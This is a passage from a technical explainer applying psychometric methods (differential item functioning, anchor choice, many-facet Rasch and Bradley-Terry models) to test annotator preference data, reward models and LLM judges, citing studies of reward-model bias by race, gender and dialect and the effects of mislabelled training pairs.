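| Prompt | Observed change | Shift in the prompt if prompts 2 to 4 are the anchors | Shift in the prompt if prompt 1 is the anchor |
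|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Change in annotators' average taste for thoroughness | | 0 | −1 |

If prompts 2 to 4 are the anchors, prompt 1 is faulty and nobody's preferences changed. If prompt 1 is the anchor, prompts 2 to 4 are faulty and annotators now care less about thoroughness. Both accounts predict every choice equally well, so more data won't show which is correct. In *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, Bechger and Maris (2014) conclude that the answers can determine only the difference in difficulty between two items, not the difficulty of a single item. They therefore define DIF as a property of pairs of items.

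The choice of anchor can matter a great deal in practice. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives an invented example of a three-question arithmetic test taken by pupils at the end of primary school or the start of secondary school. Two of the questions keep the same difficulty relative to each other at both levels, while the third becomes easier or harder relative to them. Half of the secondary pupils reach a certain pass mark when the two stable questions are the anchors, but only about 10% do when the third question is the anchor. The third question is also a defensible anchor, because it is a plain subtraction and the only question that pupils at both levels should find easy.

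The same report includes a real change of context, in which two samples of 12-year-olds answered fifteen intelligence-test questions, 424 of them on a computer and 572 on paper. The questions looked identical, but their relative difficulties differed significantly between the versions. About 22% of the pairs of questions showed a significant change, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The questions seemed to fall into three clusters, of seven, five and three, with fairly stable relative difficulties inside each. Different children took each version, which may have contributed to these results. Bechger and colleagues interpret such clusters as measuring slightly different abilities, and suggest reporting results for each cluster instead of deleting questions until one cluster remains. If prompts about facts and prompts about advice formed two clusters, a developer could likewise report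 the preference for thoroughness separately for each.

Testers have several rules for choosing anchors, and each has its own assumption:

| Anchor | Assumption | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| All the other items | Their shifts are rare or cancel out | Many items shift in the same direction |
| The largest set of items that keep their relative positions | Items with DIF are a minority | The context affects most items |
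| A single reference item | This item did not shift | It did shift, so stable items seem to move the opposite way |
| Items picked beforehand for their content | The reason for picking them is sound | The context affects them in a way nobody expected |

Picking the largest stable set is convenient because software can do it automatically. But a thirty-second limit may well affect most prompts, and the few with answers short enough to read in time would then look faulty, even though they are the better anchors. Bechger and colleagues ask only that researchers state their rule, so that readers can decide whether they agree with it. A tester with two defensible anchors can run the analysis with each to see whether the choice changes the conclusion.

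### Checking the flagged items

Faulty items also distort the total score used for matching. The usual remedy is *purification*, in which the tester flags items, removes them from the matching score, tests all the items again with the new score, and repeats this a few times. Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF is in one direction but can worsen it when shifts in opposite directions balance out. Zwick recommends purification when the pattern is unknown. Purification can't solve the anchor problem, though. When Bechger and colleagues applied it to the intelligence test, many of the questions it flagged had kept their difficulty relative to one another.

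If 100 sound prompts are tested at the usual 5% significance level, about five will look faulty by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing company ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* adds that the false alarm rate can depend on test length, group size and the difference between the groups' averages.

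The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 prompts, each needs a p-value below 0.0005 to be flagged. The prompt in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.004 and would not be flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items instead of the chance of any false alarm. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) applies it to the logistic-regression tests.

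In very large datasets, where trivial shifts become statistically significant, the tester should decide which effect size would matter before looking at any p-values. Published limits for effect sizes conflict. One measure is how much a logistic model's R², roughly the share of variation it explains, improves when the context terms are added. An improvement of 0.10 is negligible under limits published in 1997 but large under limits from 2001. Cichrová and colleagues simulated 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length and other conditions. They found that measures based on differences in percentages classed 10% to 40% of very small effects as moderate in samples of 1,000 or more.

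The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* explains that shifts on single items can also cancel out in the total score if they go in opposite directions, or add up if they go in the same direction. For example, twenty prompts that each slightly favour brevity could all pass an item-by-item check and together still lower everyone's measured preference for thoroughness.

Replication is the best protection against flags that hold in only one sample. The tester can search for DIF in half of the annotators and check the flagged prompts in the other half. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used this design on five language model benchmarks, with models in place of people and model families such as Llama and Qwen in place of contexts. They split the models into two halves so that no developer had models in both.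 They used one half to find the questions with the least DIF between families, after three rounds of purification, and scored the models in the other half on only those questions.

The overall rankings hardly changed. But Zheng and Yang also looked at pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, and on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of these pairs changed order. Some pairs would have changed order on any shorter test, so they also scored the models on random sets of questions with the same length and the same mix of topics and difficulty. On those four benchmarks, the share of pairs that changed order was 17 to 29 percentage points higher with the low-DIF questions than with the random sets. On the fifth, WinoGrande, about a third of the pairs changed order, but just as many did with the random sets. Without the random sets, the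 WinoGrande result would have looked like an effect of DIF. A developer who drops prompts and sees the ranking of two AI models change should make the same comparison.

### Raters, items and severity in one model

Ratings bring in a further complication, because raters differ in how strict they are. The *many-facet Rasch model* separates the rater from the item and from the thing rated. For two neighbouring points on a rating scale, it states that

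$$\log \frac{P(\text{higher rating})}{P(\text{lower rating})} = \text{quality} - \text{difficulty} - \text{severity} - \text{threshold}$$

Suppose a rater is deciding whether an AI answer deserves a 5 or a 4 for completeness.

| Term | Belongs to | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The AI answer | How good the answer is | 1.5 |
| Difficulty | The criterion | How hard it is to score well on completeness | 0.6 |
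| Severity | The rater | How high this rater's bar is on every criterion | 0.4 |
| Threshold | The step on the scale | How much harder it is to get a 5 than a 4 | 0.1 |

The terms add up to 0.4, so if the rating is one of these two, it will be a 5 about 60% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1.2 would give a 5 only 40% of the time.

The model assumes that a rater is equally severe on every criterion. To test this, an analyst adds an interaction term for each combination of rater and criterion. A positive interaction on completeness means the rater is stricter about completeness than their general severity predicts. An analyst can also estimate a rater's severity separately in each context, or add an interaction between the rater and a feature of what they are rating. Psychometricians call these methods *differential rater functioning*.

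Sachdeva and Boudol used them to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech, with hatefulness in place of quality. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each survey question's difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, and let only the raters' severities and the thresholds vary. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they more readily identified signs of hate.

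This leniency towards the label was uneven, with significant interactions in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. Relative to their general severity, all the models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but generally stricter about dehumanization, violence and genocide, as on the scale built from their own ratings. For one comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally than people do.

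Sachdeva and Boudol mark results as significant from a p-value of 0.1 and mention no correction for multiple tests. With 90 interaction terms, chance would produce about nine of the 30 significant interactions. A joint test (chi-square of 500 for the 90 terms) leaves little doubt that some interactions are real, but any one of them could be a false positive. Each interaction is relative to the model's general severity, so a model with a severity of −0.5 and an interaction of +0.5 on genocide treats that question much as a typical person does.

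They then reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last. The raters, comments and questions stayed the same, so only the context changed. Most models became more severe, and the change was significant for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. For these four, the odds of a more hateful rating were 1.31 to 1.84 times as high in the original order as in the reversed order. At 1.84, a model that was evenly split between two neighbouring ratings in the original order would choose the more hateful one 35% of the time after the reversal. The four also scored lowest of the nine models on a general capability index. Asking one question at a time had an effect of similar size on MiniMax M2.5, though the models' ranking by severity mostly stayed the same.

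Finally, Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether a model's severity depended on whom a comment was about. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 had significant interactions. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its general severity predicted, and the models generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. The analysis used up to 5,990 comments per model, enough for small effects to be significant, so these effects are common but may not be large.

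These interactions measure how the models differ from the people who set the scale, so they may be partly due to the people. If human raters underestimated the hatefulness of comments about some group, a model that judged those comments accurately would appear biased.

### The annotators' own identities

Evidence suggests that human ratings on this scale depend on who is rating. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) analysed the same collection of human ratings and estimated the severity of 4,276 Black and white annotators twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. The typical Black annotator had 1.42 times the odds of giving a more hateful rating when a comment targeted Black people rather than white people, with the other terms in the model held equal. For the typical white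 annotator, the odds ratio was 0.97, almost no difference.

Annotators within each group varied widely. The estimates for individuals are weak because the data contain fewer than two ratings of comments about white people for each of these annotators, but the medians of large groups are more reliable. Two other methods, one with an interaction for each annotator and one for each pairing of annotator group and target group, also showed that people tended to see more hate in comments about their own racial group. With the second method, the effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latino ones.

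Sachdeva and colleagues call this "sensitivity" rather than bias, since there is no correct rating to compare with. They think the heightened sensitivity of minority groups is often desirable, because those annotators have experience that others lack. A developer who treated the difference as an artifact and adjusted everyone to the average would remove that knowledge from the ratings.

### When there is no scale with several items

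Many preference datasets contain only choices between answers, with no set of related items from which to calculate a matching score. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis developed *Bradley-Terry trees* for such paired comparisons. The analyst needs repeated comparisons among the same few answers and data on each annotator or session, such as age, device or time limit.

The procedure first fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's judgements, then tests whether the answers' scores drift as each recorded fact changes. If they do, it splits the data on the fact with the strongest evidence of drift, at the value that most improves the fit. It repeats this within each part until it finds no more significant drift. The analyst doesn't have to choose the groups beforehand. For example, the resulting tree might show that scores change only below 45 seconds per judgement, and only for people who work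 on a phone. *Model-based Recursive Partitioning Meets Item Response Theory* (Kopf, 2013) uses the same kind of partitioning to find DIF in multi-item tests.

The tree may split off people on phones only because their choices are less consistent, so a split doesn't establish that preferences changed. The analyst can check whether they did by running the Swait-Louviere test on the two branches.

A single rating question is even harder to test. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, proposes a method for comparing one question across many groups. It uses an ordered-category model with a normally distributed underlying response. All groups, or contexts, share the same thresholds, but each has its own average and spread. A penalty pulls the groups' estimates towards one another so that only well-supported differences remain,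 and Padgett recommends trying many penalty strengths to see which differences persist.

Padgett suggests flagging a group if its average is more than about 0.25 standard deviations from the overall average and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. At the middle of the distribution, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations is a change of about ten percentage points, for example from 50% of ratings being 5 or lower overall to 60% in the timed session. A difference of more than 10% in discrimination (the inverse of the spread) also justifies a flag.

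The method can't determine the cause of a difference it flags. In Padgett's example, people in Indonesia gave higher answers than average to a question about happiness. They may be happier, or they may tend to give higher answers to such questions, and one question isn't enough to tell which. Padgett says the method shouldn't replace an analysis of several items when that is possible. A developer who has only an overall rating of each answer can use the method to choose which contexts to study more closely.

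### Consistent answers to a different question

Consistency checks miss annotators who always read "helpful" as "informative", because these annotators agree with themselves on every repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for them with differential item functioning (DIF) analysis or by studying how annotators interpret the criteria.

Suppose half of the annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and the other half emotionally supportive. Each prompt has one detailed answer and one warm answer, and each annotator chooses the answer that fits their own reading 90% of the time. When the prompt is purely factual, such as a question about how vaccines work, even the second half prefer the detailed answer because the question doesn't call for emotional support.

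| Prompt | Reading of "helpful" | Choose the detailed answer | Change their choice on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How vaccines work | Informative | 90% | 18% |
| How vaccines work | Supportive | 90% | 18% |
| Coping with a death in the family | Informative | 90% | 18% |
| Coping with a death in the family | Supportive | 10% | 18% |

The last column is the same throughout, so no consistency check will find anything wrong, but a DIF analysis would. If the tester matches annotators on their choices for factual prompts and compares the two halves on the prompt about a death, the odds ratio is 81.

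To run that comparison, the tester must know which annotators to group together. Annotators' readings might vary with something on record, such as the country where they live or the version of the instructions they received. If they don't, the tester can use a *mixture model* to search for hidden groups. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes how this approach can find groups of students for whom exam questions differ in relative difficulty, without using any information about the students.

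The prompts must also include cases where the two readings lead to different choices. If the most informative answer is always the most supportive one, both halves will make the same choices and no analysis can tell them apart. If half of the prompts are emotional, the prompts form two clusters and the anchor problem returns. The analysis will show that two readings of the instructions exist, but the developer has to say which one was intended.

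DIF analysis cannot detect an unintended reading that all the annotators share, because no group differs from any other, but interviews can. The interviewer should ask annotators what they take "helpful" to mean before they start rating, since people readily invent reasons afterwards, as Wu's participants did when they defended answers they had rejected. It also helps to show annotators a detailed answer and a comforting one to the same sad message, and ask which is more helpful and why. A developer can hold a dozen such interviews at little cost before paying for any ratings.

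## Testing the reward model itself

Sound preference data doesn't guarantee a sound reward model. Suppose annotators judge savings advice the same way no matter who asks for it. A reward model trained on their choices may still score the same advice differently when the user mentions being a woman, because the network learned associations from its pretraining text. Training can also hide a context effect that is present in the data, for example when a developer pools choices made with and without a time limit.

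A reward model can treat a difference between people as a difference between prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. These experts ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. The reward model can learn from this that specialised questions call for jargon, which is bad for a layperson who asks one.

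A developer has to test the reward model as well as the annotators. Tests of the model can only cover contexts that appear in its input, such as the wording of the request or what users say about themselves.

### Scores under different prompts have no common scale

The obvious test is to compare the average reward in two contexts, but the usual training method makes this comparison meaningless. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, Bradley-Terry training minimises

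$$\text{loss} = -\log \text{logistic}\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Now add a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to that prompt. The difference inside the brackets becomes

$$\big[r(x, y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$$

so the loss stays the same. The constant can be different for every prompt. The choices therefore determine how much better one answer is than another answer to the same prompt, but not whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

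For example, a man and a woman ask for savings advice, and each prompt has the same thorough answer and the same brief one.

| Reward model | Man's prompt (thorough, brief) | Woman's prompt (thorough, brief) | Average for the man minus average for the woman | Chance of choosing the thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% for both |
| With 1 added for the woman's prompt | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.5, 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% for both |

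The two reward models fit any set of within-prompt choices equally well, but they disagree about which user's answers score higher. In factor-model terms, each prompt has its own intercept, which the data don't determine. In practice the intercepts aren't completely random, because one network scores all the prompts and will often give similar prompts similar intercepts. But the loss doesn't correct an intercept that drifts.

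This limit applies only to effects that are the same for every answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompts rarely affect rewards this uniformly. For instance, the ideal summary is shorter than the ideal piece of creative writing, so the type of task changes the difference in reward between a concise answer and a long one. Ordinary preference data can reveal this effect because it compares answers to the same prompt.

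### What it takes to compare across prompts

One way to fix the constants is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. If comparisons link all the prompts, the rewards share one harmless additive constant instead of having a separate one for each prompt.

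Sun and colleagues also expect comparisons between answers to different prompts to contain fewer errors, because such answers tend to differ more in quality. They tested this with 40,000 comparisons for each of six language models on two datasets. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better answers than those trained on comparisons within prompts, and the advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar.

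However, the annotators in these experiments were simulated by an existing reward model with random errors added. A reward model can score any answer, but a person may not know whether a recipe is a better answer than a poem, and may instead choose the answer to the request they find more worthwhile. If the simulated annotator had learned from comparisons within prompts, its scale across prompts was arbitrary too. The evaluation also picked the best answer to each prompt separately, so it didn't check whether scores had become comparable between prompts.

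A developer can instead collect some ratings on a scale with described points, such as "5: correct, but leaves out something the user needs", and train the reward model to match them. Or the developer can give every prompt an anchor answer of known value and measure other scores relative to that answer's score. Scoring the same response under both prompts also lets the tester remove the constants without estimating them.

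| Method | What it provides | What the tester must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across prompts | One scale for all prompts | People judge the answers and not the requests, and by the same standard as within a prompt |
| Anchored ratings or answers | A fixed point under each prompt | Raters are equally severe under both prompts, or the anchor answer is equally good under both |
| The same response under both prompts | Differences from which the constant cancels | The feature that changed should make no difference to how good the response is |

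### One response under two prompts

Scoring the same response twice is the cheapest of these methods, because it needs no annotators. The test has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in one feature, where the developer has declared that this feature must not matter.
2. Have a language model write several responses to each version of the prompt.
3. Score every response under both versions and subtract one score from the other.
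4. Average these differences separately for the responses written for each version.
5. Take the midpoint of the two averages as the constant part, and half the gap between them as the part that depends on the response.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as white or black, or as male or female. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept those with no words, such as "she", that would have to change for the other version. The reward model therefore scored the same text under both prompts.

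A response sampled under a white prompt scored 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the black one. A response sampled under a black prompt also scored higher under the white prompt, but only by 0.153. If $k$ is the constant and $b$ is a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for, then

$$k + b = 0.331 \qquad\qquad k - b = 0.153$$

which gives $k = 0.242$ and $b = 0.089$. The same calculation works for gender.

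| Feature changed | Gain for responses written for white or male prompts | Gain for responses written for black or female prompts | Constant | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (white minus black) | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gender (male minus female) | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The white prompt gave the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons and the male prompt in 73.8%. These percentages mostly reflect the constant, which could have had the opposite sign without making the reward model fit its training data any worse, so they are less alarming than they look.

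The split into $k$ and $b$ assumes that the bonus is the same size for both groups. The race figures would fit just as well if the constant were 0.153 and only responses written for white prompts received a bonus, of 0.178. But the gap of 0.178 between the two averages doesn't depend on this assumption. If a response written for a white user and one written for a black user score equally under the black prompt, the first scores 0.178 higher on average under the white prompt, which corresponds to a 54% win rate in a Bradley-Terry model. For gender, the gap is 0.291 and the win rate is 57%.

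These effects are fairly small, but they may be underestimates because the test left out every response that mentioned the user's race or gender in words that needed swapping. A tester who wants a confidence interval should resample whole pairs of prompts, not single responses.

### Why training picks up only the bonus

Developers often train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

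The table applies the race figures to two responses that would both score 1 without any effect of race.

| Prompt | Score of the response written for a white user | Score of the response written for a black user | Scores minus the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.17 | 1.08 | +0.04 and −0.04 |
| Black | 0.83 | 0.92 | −0.04 and +0.04 |

When the algorithm subtracts the average, it removes the constant but not the bonus, which pushes the language model to write one kind of response for white users and another for black users. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse when the responses are otherwise about equally good, because the bonus then accounts for most of the difference in their rewards.

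The constant still matters when a developer uses raw scores. If a filter discarded every response scoring below 1, it would keep both responses to the white prompt and discard both responses to the black prompt.

Demir and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to see whether the bonus had this effect. They first had a language model sort 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether race or gender should change the answer, following a policy written with domain experts.

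| Label | Meaning | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Both users should get the same advice, in the same depth and tone | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
| Dependent | A correct answer needs the information | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

The test above used only the invariant pairs, because a response that lists female filmmakers should score differently when the user asks for male ones. Demir and colleagues accept that people could dispute some of the labels.

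They first trained the model on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, after which it treated the groups much alike. A thousand steps of ordinary GRPO on invariant pairs then made its answers more helpful but also more different between groups. Of the methods they tried, ordinary GRPO produced the largest gap between groups on yes-or-no decisions about people. It also got the lowest scores from language-model judges for equal substance, equal tone, equal assumptions about ability, and avoiding unprompted remarks about race or gender.

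Their most successful remedy uses the same technique as the test. It takes the responses written for a man, changes the gendered words to refer to a woman, and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the responses written for her. Training then penalises any gap between the average scores of the two sets, and does the same under the man's prompt. Because each comparison uses a single prompt, the constants cancel.

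The judges scored the model highest with this remedy, and its reward on ordinary prompts was about the same as with plain GRPO. But the responses written for a group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher under that group's prompt than the converted responses did, and no remedy kept the model as even-handed as it was before GRPO. When the training data also included dependent pairs, the gap on yes-or-no decisions was as large as with plain GRPO. The model also did worse than the plain GRPO model on questions where the groups should be treated differently.

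The judges' individual scores are noisy. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because most scores were near the maximum. Averages over many pairs are more reliable.

The results also depended on the evaluation. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, ordinary GRPO looked no worse than the remedies. Another remedy, which made the model's next-word probabilities similar under both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly in open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", that model described a champion of gender inclusion, but when asked about a male one, it listed general management tasks.

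### Rewriting the response and keeping its content

A tester can also hold the prompt fixed and change the response in a way that shouldn't affect its quality. The constant then doesn't affect the comparison, because both scores come from the same prompt.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, did this with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and rewrote the prompts and answers using 20 rules for grammar and spelling. Then they checked how often 17 reward models still gave the better answer the higher score.

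All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One prompt asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model scored the refusal higher than the answer that gave out a PIN, but it reversed that ranking after the rewriting rules dropped the word "is" from the question and changed the wording of the answers.

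In another test, the prompt was in African American Language and the same answer was written in both that variety and mainstream English. Every reward model scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. Training on these scores would push a language model to answer in mainstream English even when the user writes in African American Language. Some developers may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that didn't. Under the declaration described earlier, the loss of accuracy is an artifact, but the choice of which variety to answer in could well go on the undecided list.

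The results depend on how natural the rewriting is. Speakers who checked the spelling rules rated them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs that people had written, mostly from Twitter, six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts weren't responses to prompts, so they are an imperfect test too. A tester could find out how much of the effect comes from unusual spelling in general by adding the same number of meaningless misspellings to the mainstream answers.

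Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, made a much smaller change, adding a sentence such as "I am a woman." to the start of a response. They trained reward models on public preference data, including votes on replies in Reddit forums. In the legal advice forum, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored a reply that began with "I am a woman." higher than the same reply without it 98.8% of the time, and higher than the same reply beginning with "I am a man." 90% of the time.

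Win rates like these measure how consistent an effect is but not how large. If the sentence added 0.001 to every score, its win rate would be 100%, but the effect would hardly matter. So Kumar and colleagues also added different sentences to the better and worse replies and measured how much accuracy changed from its initial 79%.

| Start of the better reply | Start of the worse reply | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
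|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | Nothing added | +9.0 |
| Nothing added | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |

The effect is large enough that one combination lowered accuracy in the human resources forum to 47%, below chance. Part of the effect comes from adding any personal statement, since replies with "I am a man." also beat replies with no statement 93% of the time. Comparing "woman" with "man" is fairer because both replies then contain a personal statement.

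The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on the Reddit forums scored "I am a woman." above "I am a man." and tended to score "I am black." above "I am white." Those trained on Anthropic's data, where AI models wrote the responses, gave the highest scores to replies with no statement about gender, and generally scored "I am white." above "I am black." The underlying language models had different patterns before this training, and training on the same data made them alike. This suggests that most of the bias came from the preference data, although nobody had written these sentences into it.

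Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect by adding three copies of each training pair with random self-descriptions and the original label. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, and training on self-descriptions about race also somewhat reduced the effect of those about gender. Keeping the original label is right only if self-descriptions should never matter, which is doubtful in a forum where people give advice from experience.

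### When a rewrite also changes quality

Rule-based edits are predictable but crude, so testers often ask a language model to rewrite responses instead. However, the model tends to change more than the tester intended. If it fixes typos while making a response more formal, the tester will attribute the effect of the corrections to formality.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting twice. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 for a formal tone and 0.3 for correct spelling.

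| Version | Tone | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Informal | Typos | 1.0 |
| Rewrite | Formal | Correct | 1.4 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Informal | Correct | 1.3 |

Comparing the rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.4, four times too large. Comparing it with the rewrite of the rewrite gives the correct 0.1, because both have been rewritten and neither has typos. The second rewrite also has the same tone as the original, so if their scores differ systematically, rewriting changes something besides tone that affects the reward. Reber and colleagues found such a difference when they changed how positive responses sounded and then changed them back.

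The method assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the intended change. The first assumption could easily fail for dialect if a language model writes awkwardly in African American Language but fluently in mainstream English. The awkwardness would then appear in only one of the two versions, and the tester would mistake its effect on the reward for an effect of dialect. In that case, it is better to have speakers of both varieties write the pairs.

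### Several wordings of one judging prompt

When a general-purpose language model acts as the judge, the wording of its prompt is another context, and changing it shouldn't change the ratings if the meaning stays the same. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test this with a model for ordered ratings:

$$P(\text{rating of } k \text{ or more}) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{discrimination} \times (\text{quality} - \text{threshold}_k)\big)$$

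Each wording has its own discrimination and thresholds, while each answer's quality is the same under all wordings. The discrimination corresponds to a loading and the thresholds to intercepts. A wording that makes the judge harsher has higher thresholds.

Choi and colleagues used four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then calculated *prompt consistency*, which measures how much the spread in estimated quality among answers with the same rating changes between wordings. Lower is better, and they accept values below 0.10. They also calculated *marginal reliability*, the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, which should be at least 0.70.

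None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on three of four criteria for news summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 1.08 on prompt consistency when rating the complexity of answers. On images, all the judges had high reliability (0.80 to 0.96) but poor consistency (0.16 to 1.32), which a developer who looked only at reliability would have missed. These judges are all older models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

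More detailed instructions usually made ratings of dialogue more consistent. For GPT-4o's ratings of naturalness, they reduced the measure of inconsistency from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it further to 0.01. Choi and colleagues recommend both, but adding reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen3 model less consistent on all five criteria. Changing from a three-point to a five-point scale improved reliability, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

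Prompt consistency does not detect a uniform shift in ratings. If one wording lowers every rating by exactly one point, the same answers still share a rating, so the variation within each rating is unchanged and the measure is a perfect 0. But the average has fallen by a point, and scalar invariance rules out this kind of shift. A tester should therefore compare the thresholds, which the model already estimates.

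Agreement between wordings also doesn't show that a judge measures what people mean by quality. For text, the judges' quality estimates generally rose with human ratings, though the correlations were only 0.2 to 0.5. For some image tasks, the estimates levelled off or fell as human ratings rose, and the correlations were close to zero.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor alarm

Developers usually check a reward model on preference pairs held out of training, counting how often it scores the chosen answer higher. Wu, who ran the experiment on swapped choices described earlier, also tested how well this accuracy measure reveals bad labels. Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, trained reward models on those pairs, and tested the models on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

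Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, was still more than 61% accurate with 30% reversed. The average difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers, called the *reward margin*, shrank much faster. It halved with 16.3% of the labels reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one, which had 2 billion parameters.

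A calculation explains the contrast. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. If a share $s$ of the labels is reversed at random, the share that favours A becomes $0.8 - 0.6s$, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly learns the score difference that corresponds to that share.

| Labels reversed | Labels that favour A | Difference in score | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
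| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | A |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | A |
| 22% | 67% | 0.69 | A |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | A |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Neither |

Accuracy depends only on the last column, which doesn't change until half of the labels are wrong. The difference in score has already halved when 22% of them are wrong.

The smaller differences can hurt the finished system. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and at 50% the picks were no better than random. But the corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising with the number of responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. The corrupted models also relied more on length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30%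 of the labels were reversed.

The damage from wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost eliminated the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left much of it intact. If this holds generally, it is a problem for preference data, because a change of context most easily reverses choices between answers that people like about equally.

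Randomly reversing labels is still a milder test than a real context effect. If hurried annotators give too much credit to tidy bullet points, they will do so in the held-out pairs as well, and a reward model that learns to reward bullet points will score higher on accuracy than one that doesn't. Wu's test labels were free of the added errors, but a developer's own held-out pairs would contain the annotators' errors.

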